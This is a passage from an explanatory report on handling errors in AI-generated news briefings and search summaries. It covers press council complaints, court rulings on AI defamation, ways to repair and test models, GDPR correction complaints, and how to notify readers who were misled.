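The Munich court also had to deal with variants, because the publishing house had saved two summaries that Google generated six days apart, with different claims in each. The court listed the claims and judged them one by one. It prohibited eight of the ten that the main claimant had challenged, including an accusation about invoices after phone calls that appeared only in the second summary. An adjudicator could do the same for the briefings by ruling on a short list of false claims and making the publisher search its records for anything equivalent.

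However, grouping complaints can make a council's statistics misleading. According to the Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026), IPSO's count of investigated complaints for 2025 included 191 "not lead" complaints, a category it had left out in earlier years. Without them, the count was 364, the same as in 2023.

### Complaints that software may have written

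In May 2026 IPSO received nearly 25,000 complaints about newspaper coverage of Misan Harriman, the chairman of London's Southbank Centre, and his comments on a knife attack in the city. Most were about the websites of the Telegraph (8,237), the Express (8,091) and the Daily Mail (7,580), and The Times accounted for 903. *IPSO notifies Information Commissioner over ‘AI-generated’ Misan Harriman complaints* (Ponsford, 2026) reported that the complaints came through a third-party platform. Newscord, a service that writes a detailed complaint when a user clicks a button, said people had used it to generate more than 100,000 complaints.

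IPSO often found several complaints about the same article, apparently from the same person but in different words. It was unsure whether the people named on the complaints had seen the text, and some objected that they had not agreed to share their data with the regulator. IPSO reported the matter to the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, and asked for guidance.

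IPSO later confirmed 22,390 complaints about the Harriman coverage for May, according to The New Arab's *UK press regulator to investigate 'smear campaign' against pro-Palestine advocate Misan Harriman*. Press Gazette put IPSO's total for all of 2025 at 6,534. Harriman had complained himself, and the newspapers had 28 days to resolve the matter with him before IPSO took it further. Newscord's founder, Nima Akram, believed the number of complaints had led to this process. IPSO said it was following its standard procedures for Harriman's complaint, and it could have done so without the other 25,000 complaints.

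A council can't discard complaints just because they look machine-written. Crux, a New Zealand news site, said that some complaints against it seemed to be AI-generated and tried to cite as many breaches as possible. The country's media council still upheld part of one, finding that Crux had failed to separate fact from opinion (Crux's *Media Council partially upholds complaints from Mr Justin Wright of Arrowtown*). Software can also help people with a good case who write badly.

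A briefing service could handle a large number of complaints better than a newspaper can. If each briefing carried a code, the publisher could check that a complaint came from the account that received the briefing, and treat 20 differently worded complaints about the same briefing as one case. The adjudicator would still need to accept complaints from people without a code, such as someone misquoted in a briefing that a friend showed them.

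### What the courts have decided

Someone whose reputation has suffered can also sue for defamation. To win in the United States, they have to show a false and defamatory statement of fact, its publication to at least one other person, fault, and damages (Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*).

Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI over an answer that one journalist, Riehl, had received from ChatGPT. Riehl had asked it to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. The answer included a false claim that Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl was suspicious and found within 90 minutes that the claim was untrue.

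*Defamation in the AI Age*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, explains that a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 for three independent reasons. First, ChatGPT's answer had not conveyed a defamatory meaning, because Riehl had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and did not believe the answer. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was less careful than a reasonable publisher. Third, he conceded that he had suffered no damage, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction.

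Walters would have had a much stronger case if Riehl, the answer's only reader, had believed it and cancelled a contract with him, so the lack of other readers was not the only reason he lost. The ruling still gives AI companies a lot of latitude. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that few such lawsuits could succeed if general disclaimers are enough to defeat them. OpenAI is also so large that it more or less sets the industry standard by which a court would judge its care.

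The Munich court, by contrast, held that Google's summaries were the company's own statements. Google had argued that it ran a search engine, which under German law is liable for other people's content only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. But the summaries began by answering "yes" to the search, arranged the material in their own way and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The first source they cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishing house.

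Google also said that people knew not to trust AI blindly and could follow the links. The court held that being able to check a statement does not excuse whoever made it, much as a newspaper is liable for a false headline even if the article is accurate. The summary was complete in itself, and nothing in it suggested that it might be unreliable. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, the publishing house might have had nobody to sue, since the claims had never appeared on the websites the summary drew on.

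The two rulings differ partly because the claimants wanted different remedies. The publishing house wanted an injunction, which doesn't require fault in Germany, so it didn't have to prove that Google had been careless. Walters wanted damages, so he had to prove fault. The Georgia court also considered one reader who knew the technology well, while the Munich court considered an ordinary user.

Both courts heard the argument that strict liability would make the technology unworkable. The Georgia court agreed, saying that on Walters's argument a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all". The Munich court said Google had provided nothing to support its similar claim about AI in search. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcomed the German decision as the accountability such systems need.

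That decision may be overturned, as Google said it disagreed and planned to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital. But *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists three other German rulings that reached similar conclusions. A Frankfurt court accepted such liability in principle under competition law, and a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. A higher court in Hamm found a similar duty under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the question nationwide.

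In the United States, the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over its former chatbot Bard, which he says produced false accusations of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (Claims Journal, 2026). At this stage the court asks only whether the allegations could amount to defamation, so the ruling doesn't mean that Google is liable. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta but dropped the case.

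Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately biased its model against him, and says he learned this from the chatbot. The judge would not rule out, before seeing any evidence, that an AI tool could review its own programming. But a chatbot generates answers about its programming the same way it generates any other answers, so they could be just as false. Google's records of how it trained and instructed Bard would be far better evidence.

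None of these cases would help the subscriber who read about fuel tax. Defamation law protects the person a statement is about, and she was only misinformed by it. The minister might have a claim, but a false report that she will raise a tax may not damage her reputation enough, and she would first have to find out about it. Even the Munich court only prohibited Google from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and didn't order the company to tell anyone who had already read them.

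### Who could judge AI outputs from outside

The Munich court noted that the EU's AI Act gives an affected person only the right to complain to the authority that supervises the market, in addition to existing remedies. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggested that the government explore creating an AI ombudsman to help people affected by the technology. An ombudsman settles individual complaints against organisations, usually free of charge.

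The simplest way to handle a complaint about a news briefing is to send it to the press council to which the publisher already belongs. IPSO and its German counterpart say their codes cover AI material, so they could take a test case without any new law. They couldn't handle complaints against Google or OpenAI, which aren't members. AI companies could set up their own council, as Meta did when it created its Oversight Board to rule on individual posts. A government could also create an ombudsman by law and make companies submit to it.

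Any of these bodies would face far more errors than a press council does. If 3% of the briefing service's output were wrong, its subscribers would receive about 2.2 million faulty briefings a year. If one recipient in a thousand complained, this one medium-sized service would generate 2,190 complaints, six times the number of separate cases IPSO investigated in 2025. An adjudicator could cope only by ruling on errors instead of individual complaints, so that one decision about fuel tax covered all 400 subscribers, including those who had never complained.

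Voluntary membership is a more serious weakness. The Guardian and the Financial Times have never joined IPSO, and an AI company that disliked a council's rulings could leave. British financial firms, by contrast, must accept the jurisdiction of the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decisions bind a firm once the customer accepts them.

The objection to doing the same for AI outputs is that a state-backed body would be deciding what is true about politics. This is a good reason to keep its task narrow. For the briefing service, it would only have to decide whether a briefing matched its source article. A chatbot that answers from the open web may have no agreed source to compare with, so there is a real risk that the body would have to decide what is true.

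Press councils also have few ways to punish anyone. IPSO can fine members up to £1 million for serious and systemic failures, but it issued no fines in its first ten years. The Telegraph refused to answer IPSO's question and still only had to publish a ruling. According to the Press Recognition Panel, which assesses whether British press regulators meet official standards, upheld complaints and settlements made up less than 4% of all complaints IPSO recorded in 2025. IPSO reported a favourable outcome in 68% of investigations. Both figures can be right, because IPSO investigates only a small share of the complaints it receives. The low share of successes may also partly reflect a large number of weak complaints.

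Giving adjudicators the power to demand records might be more useful than larger fines. They could check the briefing, the source article and the test results instead of relying on the publisher's account, and they could treat a refusal to provide these records as a breach in itself, as Ofcom does when a broadcaster can't produce a recording.

People would also need a way to challenge decisions not to investigate. IPSO has an independent reviewer who can make its committee reconsider a case if the process was flawed, but IPSO's *Our complaints process* limits this to complaints it has investigated. If IPSO's staff or committee had decided at the outset that one subscriber's briefing did not raise a possible breach, she could not ask the reviewer to examine that decision.

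## Repairing the system and checking that the error is gone

A press council can order the briefing service to publish a correction about fuel tax, but that won't stop the software from repeating the mistake. The publisher also has to repair whatever caused the error. A repair can easily be too narrow, so that the system handles the request somebody complained about but still fails on a slightly different one, as happened to Google in January 2026.

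### Google's liver-test summaries

The British Liver Trust (2026), a charity, says that in early 2025 it noticed a misleading AI Overview for the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". The Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, a report by British health charities, says the ranges were accurate only for adult men. Three of the sources were American and one was Indian, and the charities said the figures could differ from British ones by up to tenfold. The summary also lacked context. Some people with serious liver disease have normal results, while 20% of people with results outside the range have a healthy liver.

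The charities presented their report to Google in July 2025, according to Patient Information Forum's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*. The report apparently had little effect on this summary, because The Guardian found the same problem when it investigated Google's health answers six months later.

On 11 January 2026, The Guardian reported that Google had removed the summaries for that search and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Two days later, both searches showed only excerpts from ordinary results, as Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed. But searches for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", which use the common abbreviation for liver function test, still produced a summary. Google said it was reviewing these new examples, according to The Independent's *Google removes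 multiple AI health summaries*.

Google declined to comment on individual removals but said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and had support from good websites. This doesn't necessarily contradict the charities. A range may be correct for a 40-year-old man but lead a woman who compares her own results with it to wrongly conclude that she is well. A reviewer who only checked the numbers against the sources would miss that risk.

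Google complained that many of The Guardian's examples of misleading AI health summaries were "incomplete screenshots", according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. Google said that, as far as it could tell, the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. The complaint is reasonable in principle, since a cropped screenshot can leave out a warning. But the charities couldn't recover the full summaries by searching again, because a repeated search can produce a different summary. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI health guidance harms someone, no record of it exists outside the platform.

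Nobody appears to have published a systematic retest of the liver questions, but Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested Google's health answers more broadly in *Does the Citation Matter?* They sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and got an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. Doctors had written a marking scheme for each question. When a scheme named a specific false or harmful claim that an answer should avoid, 22.2% of the AI Overviews contained it. The questions were much longer than most searches, with a median of 31 words, and a language model did the marking, so the rate for everyday searches could be quite different.

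In November the liver charity, now called Liver UK, joined Cancer Research UK and others in a letter asking the British government to set safety standards for AI health information. They also called for monitoring of the effects on patients (Liver UK, 2026).

### Where to make the repair

Removing a summary for one search is only one of several possible repairs.

| Repair | What it reaches | What it can miss or break |
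|---|---|---|
| Block a request | Requests that match the block | Misses other wordings, and removes correct answers too |
| Correct or remove a source | Later answers that use that source | Misses copies elsewhere and anything the model learned in training |
| Change the prompt | All later outputs | Can distort stories that were previously correct |
| Check outputs before sending | Errors the check can recognise, whatever the request | Lets some errors through and stops some correct outputs |
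| Edit or retrain the model | Potentially everything the model writes | Can fail on other wordings, or alter unrelated answers |
| Clear caches and saved memories | Stored copies of the error | Doesn't prevent new errors, and can delete things users want |

Blocking is quick, so it is a sensible first response to dangerous advice. After AI Overviews suggested putting glue on pizza in 2024, Google said it would show the overviews for a narrower range of searches. The briefing service has no searches to block, but it could leave out fuel tax stories until its engineers find a better solution.

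A Google AI Overview wrongly implied that secondary progressive multiple sclerosis (MS) follows primary progressive MS, when they are separate diagnoses with different treatments. The MS Society corrected the summary by publishing a web page that answered the question directly. However, the charity had found the error by chance, and the Patient Information Forum report says charities can't afford to keep doing this. In the fuel tax case, the source was already right, although an editor could make its wording harder to misread.

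A change to the prompt would affect every later briefing. The publisher could tell the model never to turn "has not ruled out" into a prediction. The model might then become too cautious and write that the minister "may" raise fuel tax even after she has announced that she will.

An output check compares each briefing with the source article before it goes out. Suppose the check catches 90% of the faulty briefings and wrongly stops 2% of the correct ones. On the day of the fuel tax error, it would stop 360 of the 400 faulty briefings, along with 3,992 correct ones. If the software rewrites whatever it stops, those 3,992 subscribers get their briefings only a few seconds late, but if it drops the story, they miss the news.

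None of these changes removes text that the system has already stored. Many services cache finished answers for reuse, and a service that fixes its prompt without clearing the cache will keep sending the old answers. Chatbots that save notes about users have a similar problem. If one told a user that fuel tax would rise, it might have saved a note that she "wants an electric car because fuel tax is going up". It would then give that note to the repaired model along with her next question. The operator should look for such notes but should probably let the user see any change, since the notes are about her.

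### Editing the model

Some errors come from false information that the model learned in training. Retraining a large model from scratch to remove one of them would be far too expensive. The company can instead use fine-tuning, which continues the training with new examples, or model editing, which alters a small part of the model to replace a particular fact.

*Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines three criteria for a successful edit. The model must give the new fact in response to the original question, and also in response to paraphrases and questions whose answers depend on that fact. Its answers to unrelated questions must stay the same. These criteria also apply to other repairs. For example, Google's removal of the liver summaries worked for the original question but failed for the paraphrases.

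Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editing methods on two small open-weight models. One of their examples changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, from French to English. (The new fact is wrong, but the aim is to see whether the edit works.) The methods look for a small change, Δ, to a block of the model's parameters, *W*:

$$\Delta^* = \arg\min_{\Delta} \|(W+\Delta)k - m\|_2$$

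Here *k* is the model's internal representation of the name "Darrieux" as it enters the block, and *m* is the representation that would lead the model to answer "English". The edit changes the block so that its output for *k* is as close as possible to *m*.

The edited models completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but they also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods did very badly on negated sentences like this in all four datasets, and all did much worse when asked whether the new fact was true or false. Liu and colleagues suspect that the edit merely ties the name to the word "English". This seems plausible, because these models process text from left to right, so *k* is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not".

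More recent results are mixed. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that edited models tended to return to their original opinions when challenged, especially when the challenge continued in different words. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) trained models to reason about the new facts step by step, and the edits held up better when the questions changed. Accuracy was above 80% for facts taken from ordinary prose, a clear improvement but still too low for medical advice.

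Model editing would be the wrong repair for the fuel tax error. The model was given the correct article and summarised it badly, so there is no stored fact to replace. Fine-tuning on good summaries of cautious statements might help. A publisher that rents its model may not be able to edit or fine-tune it, and would then have to rely on the prompt and the output check.

### Testing whether the repair worked

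The test should begin with a description of the error that doesn't depend on the exact words, such as "states or implies that the minister has decided to raise fuel tax". The publisher can then search its output records for as many variants as possible and collect the requests, settings and articles that led to them. Somebody also has to invent new requests, because the next user may ask in a way that nobody has tried. For Google's liver summaries, the list might include these:

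| Type of request | Example | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" | One range for everybody |
| Keywords | "lft reference range" | The same |
| Different user | "normal liver results for a woman of 70 in the UK" | Ranges for men, or from another country |
| Negative | "which liver test results are not normal" | A statement that any result outside the range means disease |
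| True or false | "do normal results mean my liver is healthy" | "Yes" |
| Unrelated | "how do I prepare for a blood test" | A worse answer than before |

Testers should use both full questions and keywords. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that searches phrased as questions produced an AI Overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other searches. A tester who tried only keywords might see few summaries and wrongly conclude that Google had fixed the problem. Testers should also count "no answer" separately from "correct answer", since a system that refuses every question about livers would otherwise get a perfect score.

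For the briefing service, the testers would ask the same question from different user profiles. They could use accounts with long and short reading histories, different languages, and saved memories that contain the error. They should run each request several times, and save the exact wording, the answer and the time, as NHS Knowledge and Library Services recommends for AI Overviews.

The publisher needs to set the pass mark before it sees the results, and it should run the same test on the old version. Suppose the repaired system produces no false statement about fuel tax in 300 varied requests. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be about 1%, so if 12,000 of the next day's briefings cover the story, as many as 120 could be wrong. But the original fault affected only one briefing in 500, or 24 of the 12,000. The test therefore can't show that the repair helped, because even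 the unrepaired system would have had a 55% chance of passing ($0.998^{300}$).

The publisher would need about 1,500 clean results to be reasonably sure that the error rate was below one in 500, and about 15,000 to be as sure that it was below one in 5,000. It could easily generate 15,000 briefings, but reading them would take 750 hours. Software could search them for the one false claim, and people could check the briefings it flags and a random sample of the rest.

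A smaller test can work if the requests are harder. If the engineers find a set of difficult requests on which the old version fails one time in ten, 300 error-free results from the repaired version are very strong evidence that the repair works on requests like those. These results don't measure the error rate for ordinary subscribers.

The pass mark should also cover damage caused by the repair. If the old version correctly reported 490 of 500 real tax announcements and the new one reports only 470, the repair has probably made the model too cautious, and the engineers should try again. They shouldn't just add each failed request to the prompt and rerun the same test, because the system could pass by handling only those requests. An auditor can prevent this by keeping half of the requests secret from the engineers.

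A repair that passes the test may not last. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that further training removed edited facts more readily than facts from the original training. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that fine-tuning removed edits, although in one experiment it made some failed edits succeed. Both papers tested models that are now old and small. A new model may also respond differently to an instruction that worked on its predecessor. The publisher should keep the test and rerun it at regular intervals and after every change to the model or prompt.

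### When the source was wrong

Sometimes the software correctly summarises an article that is itself wrong. When the newsroom corrects the article, the system should fetch the new version and delete any scripts and cached answers it made from the old one. The publisher can also use its output records to find the briefings that repeated the mistake.

Copies on other websites are much harder to deal with. According to the Patient Information Forum report, the private healthcare company Bupa found that a dental site had copied one of its blog posts, and that Google's summary cited the dental site instead of Bupa. If Bupa had then corrected its own post, the summary could have kept using the old text.

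Academic journals have a more elaborate system for marking work that nobody should rely on. A journal that retracts a paper normally leaves it online to keep the scholarly record complete. It publishes a notice giving the reasons, links the notice to the paper, adds "Retracted" to the title and stamps the word across the pages of the PDF. Crossref, a non-profit that registers identifiers for academic papers, also offers a free database of retractions compiled by the website Retraction Watch.

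A human reader can hardly miss the retraction stamp on a PDF, but software that extracts the text may lose it. Copies elsewhere may never have had the stamp, and a model trained before the retraction can't have learned about it.

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Mike Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to assess 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other serious concerns. They asked about each paper 30 times, and none of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or any of those concerns. They also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked ten times whether each was true. The model said yes, or something close to it, about two-thirds of the time. In another study, reported by MIT Technology Review in September 2025, researchers asked GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. It referred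 to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three.

Both models are out of date, and newer ones that search the web have a better chance of finding a retraction notice. Instead of relying on that search, an operator can have its software look up each paper's identifier in the database before the model reads it, and recheck the papers behind stored answers every week. This works only when the system can identify the paper it is using. Agnoli and colleagues found that 20.8% of the statements in Google's health summaries were factual claims without a citation, and about 9% of the summaries cited nothing.

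### The right to have false personal data corrected

Under Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the EU have a legal right to make an organisation correct inaccurate personal data about them without undue delay. Article 5(1)(d) also obliges the organisation to take every reasonable step to keep the data accurate. These rules work well enough for a wrong address in a customer database, where somebody can find the entry and change it, but a language model has no such entry.

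The Austrian privacy group noyb tested these rules in April 2024 with a complaint against OpenAI. ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong birthday for a public figure, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024). OpenAI reportedly said it could block information about him but could not correct the date alone. Blocking would remove the false birthday, but it would also hide all the accurate information about him, and the law gives him a right to have the data corrected.

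The second complaint was about a much worse error. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf in March. By then ChatGPT had begun searching the web when people asked about a person, and it no longer repeated the accusation. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, and it wants the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model. A regulator could check the repair by turning off web search and asking about Holmen in many different ways. Even if the accusation never appeared, the test would only put an upper limit on how often it might return.

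No decision on either complaint has been made public. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) now leads both cases because OpenAI has its European base in Ireland. The Austrian complaint reached the DPC's complaint-handling unit in January 2025 and was still pending that December, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The Norwegian complaint was still pending around November 2026, about 20 months after noyb filed it.

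Other European regulators have little room to act in the meantime. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine because the DPC had become the lead authority months before the regulator finalised its decision, as PPC Land explains. Canada's regulators have got further, finding in May 2026 that ChatGPT had produced inaccuracies about individuals and that Canadians had faced obstacles to correcting their personal information, according to Daily Sabah. OpenAI has since narrowed the personal information it uses to train new models.

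In at least one dispute about AI training, the DPC treated the complaint as resolved after a company promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training runs (DPC, 2026). The complainant had objected to the use of the data, but had not asked for a correction. For someone in Holmen's position, the same promise would keep the data out of the next model but would not change the current one.

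## Finding and telling the users who were shown an error

A repair protects the next day's readers, but some subscribers have already read that fuel tax will rise. Most of them have no reason to doubt it, so the publisher has to find them and tell them about the error.

### Why readers won't correct themselves

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, found that a wrong summary can make people misremember an event they saw themselves. Participants watched an animated video of a red car hitting a pedestrian at a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign. A day or two later they read a summary of the video, and some of the summaries named the wrong sign. When asked which sign they had seen, 83.6% of those who had read an accurate summary answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one. Telling participants that AI had written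 the summary made no difference, and neither did how much they trusted AI in general, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026).

The researchers themselves put the wrong sign into the summaries, as SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) points out, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary AI errors distort memory. When the researchers asked ChatGPT and Gemini for 20 summaries of the videos, the most striking fault was that 19 left out the collision. The question had only two answers, and if about half of the 328 people in the analysis read a misleading summary, 44.8% is too close to 50% to rule out guessing, although SmarterArticles calls it worse than a coin toss. The false sign may have replaced people's memory of the real one or just left many of them unsure.

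Other experiments give less clear results for summaries. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes one in which people who read a misleading summary had slightly more false memories than others, but the difference could have been due to chance. Talking to a misleading chatbot had a much stronger effect. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) found that false memories from an interview with a chatbot were still as common a week later.

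Subscribers to a news briefing are probably easier to mislead than the people in these experiments, because they never saw the minister speak and can't check the text against their own memory. They may also not realise that the text influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), which gave people AI summaries alongside user reviews, the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as people ranked it first. A publisher that asked subscribers whether the false statement had misled them would therefore get unreliable answers.

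### Tracing the recipients

Suppose the fuel tax error were worse. The article goes into 12,000 of the day's briefings, and in 1,500 of them the software adds a quotation in which the finance minister announces the rise.

The publisher should start by searching for the article rather than the quotation. Its output record lists the sources for each briefing, so the publisher can rule out the 188,000 briefings that didn't use the article. If the engineers know that the fault began with a change to the prompt at 6 a.m., they can also rule out every briefing written before then.

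Searching the remaining 12,000 for the exact words of the quotation would miss many of its variants. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained language models on false posts that put the number of arson arrests during Australia's bushfires at 183. Of the models' 36 answers about the fires, 15 included a claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 from models trained on neutral text. A search for "183" would have missed more than half of those 15 answers.

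The publisher could instead have software extract every statement that a briefing attributes to the minister and look for it in the article. This works well for direct quotations, because a real one should appear there word for word. It works less well when the model has turned the invented quotation into reported speech ("the minister confirmed that drivers will pay more"). It will also flag some correct briefings, such as Welsh ones, where the model has translated the minister's words.

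Suppose this search finds 1,350 of the 1,500 faulty briefings and wrongly flags 338 correct ones. The publisher can send notices straight away, or have people read some of the briefings first. If it takes 30 seconds to check the relevant passage, and the people checking make no mistakes, its options look like this:

| Who gets a notice | Reading time | Misled people reached | Misled people missed | Needless notices |
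|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone whose briefing the search flagged | None | 1,350 | 150 | 338 |
| The same, after people have read the flagged briefings | 14 hours | 1,350 | 150 | 0 |
| Everyone whose briefing people found to be wrong, after reading all 12,000 | 100 hours | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone whose briefing used the article | None | 1,500 | 0 | 10,500 |

Reading the flagged briefings is clearly worthwhile unless the error is urgent. It is harder to justify reading the other 10,312, because finding each additional affected user would take about 34 minutes of work.

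A random sample of the unflagged briefings would show roughly how many people the search had missed, as in the audit of error rates. Seven invented quotations in a sample of 500 would suggest that it had missed about 140 people, though the true number might be from 70 to 300.

The affected users of a chatbot or search engine are harder to trace. The false answers may have no source article in common, so the operator would have to search users' requests, for instance for questions about liver tests. Many people also use search engines without signing in. Google could show them a notice when they next make a similar search in the same browser, but they would never see it if they had changed phones or cleared their cookies.

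### Choosing whom to alarm

Whether to write to a group of people depends on how many of them received the error and how much a notice matters to those who did. Let *p* be the share of the group that received it, *B* the benefit of telling someone who did, and *C* the harm of bothering someone who didn't. A notice to the whole group does more good than harm if

$$p \times B > (1-p) \times C$$

Among the 1,688 people whose briefings the search flagged, *p* is 80%, so notifying all of them would send one needless notice for every four useful ones. Almost any error worth correcting would justify that many needless notices. Among the 10,312 others, *p* is about 1.5%, so notifying all of them would send 68 needless notices for each misled person.

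The search has already found nine-tenths of the misled readers, so the publisher should judge the extra notices by how few more misled readers they would reach. The ratio over all 12,000 people is only seven to one, but it makes writing to everyone look more worthwhile than it is because it includes the readers already found.

Sixty-eight needless notices are probably too many for an invented quotation about fuel tax. But if the briefings had wrongly told parents that a recalled baby formula was safe, the publisher should write to all 12,000 without waiting for a search. It can later send a second message to those whose briefings contained the error.

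### When an error deserves a notice

*B* is hard to quantify, but it depends mostly on how much harm the error could do and whether the reader can still avoid it. A subscriber who read the wrong date for an election needs to know before polling day. After that, a notice can't help her vote, though she may still want to know why she found the polling station closed.

| What the error could do | If the reader can still act on it | If it is too late |
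|---|---|---|
| Harm someone's health, finances, legal rights or chance to vote | Write immediately to everyone who may have received it | Write to everyone who probably received it, in case they can undo some of the damage |
| Give a false idea of public affairs, or of what somebody said or did | Write to everyone who probably received it, by the next briefing at the latest | Put a note in their next briefing |
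| Hardly anything, such as a misspelt street name | Fix the stored copy | Fix the stored copy |

Here "probably" means that a search has flagged the briefing or a person has found the error in it. "May have" means that the briefing used the same article or came from the same faulty version of the system.

The publisher also has to be sure that the statement is false. Checking a quotation against the article takes a minute, but a disputed medical claim may take days to resolve. If the claim is dangerous, it would be sensible to tell readers at once that it is in doubt and ask them not to rely on it until they hear more.

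Some of the 1,500 people won't have opened their briefings yet, and the publisher can replace those copies. This is the best correction available, because the reader never encounters the error. A 2026 research synthesis on the Social Science Research Council's website found that corrective information worked most consistently when people received it before the falsehood. The publisher shouldn't rely too much on its record of who has opened their briefing, though, because some email programs load every message automatically, which can make an unread briefing look as if it has been read.

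The minister should get a notice as well, since she may not otherwise learn that the software has falsely attributed statements to her 1,500 times.

### What the notice should contain

People often keep reasoning from a false statement after learning that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. A correction works better if it replaces the false account with another one. *Adherence to Misinformation on Social Media Through Socio-Cognitive and Group-Based Processes* (2022), a review of the research, gives the example of a report that wrongly described some victims as elderly. People relied on it less when the correction added that the victims were young hockey players than when it said only that they weren't elderly. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) likewise says that people need a coherent alternative explanation.

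So a notice that merely says "your briefing contained an inaccuracy" is unlikely to achieve much. For the invented quotation, the publisher could write:

> **Correction to your briefing of Tuesday 3 March**
>
> The finance minister has not decided whether to raise fuel tax. Your briefing quoted her as saying that she would. She did not say this. The software that writes your briefing made up the quotation. On Monday she told reporters only that she had not ruled out a rise. We are sorry for the mistake. If you passed the briefing on to anyone, please send them this too.

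Under the text, the publisher should link to the article and to the subscriber's own briefing, with the false passage marked. It should also give the address of a person who can answer questions. An editor should write the notice, and the system should deliver it word for word. If the software rewrote it for each subscriber, it might add new mistakes to some of the corrections.

This notice repeats the false claim, and people often object that repeating a claim in order to correct it makes readers believe it more. The evidence for that is weak when readers have already seen the claim. *The Corrections Dilemma*, by Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, cites research showing that corrections very rarely backfire. The subscriber also needs to recognise the statement she read so that she knows what was wrong.

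The objection is stronger for people who never saw the quotation. Repeating a claim makes it seem more accurate, and *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* notes that even people who know the subject well are susceptible to this. If the publisher repeated the quotation in a message to all 12,000 users, it would introduce 10,500 of them to a false quotation. Those 10,500 should get a message without it, such as: "The finance minister has not decided whether to raise fuel tax. Some of Tuesday's briefings misreported what she said. Check yours here."

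### How quickly a correction wears off

The best evidence on how long the effects of fact-checks last comes from eight experiments during the 2020 American election campaign, with 17,629 participants. Some participants read false claims followed by fact-checks, and the researchers asked about the claims again in later weeks. According to the published article, 66% of the fact-checks' effect on beliefs remained after one week and 50% after more than two.

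Both figures were wrong, and *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* corrects them to 48.9% after one week and 34.3% after more than two. The later figure is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. The researchers followed six claims for that long, and only one fact-check, about a remark attributed to Donald Trump, still had a clear effect.

The effect is the difference between people who saw the fact-check and people who didn't, so it also shrinks if those who never saw it gradually forget the false claim. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that half of the people who read a fact-check believed the falsehood again within a week. Readers may also forget an invented quotation in one briefing, but a reader who hears the claim again from friends could easily come to believe it again.

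Unlike a newspaper, a briefing service can identify the people who received the false quotation. When it next sends them a story about fuel tax, it can add a fixed sentence saying that the minister had not announced a rise in March. The reminder would arrive when they were thinking about the subject, which is probably more useful than a second notice a week later.

Despite the fading, the publisher should send the first notice promptly, because until it arrives the reader may repeat the claim to others or make a decision based on it. For errors that could cause harm, the publisher should aim to write within hours. For most others, the next morning's briefing is soon enough, much as WNYC tries to correct an error in its next newscast. If the reader doesn't open that briefing, the publisher should send an email.

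### What an admission costs the publisher

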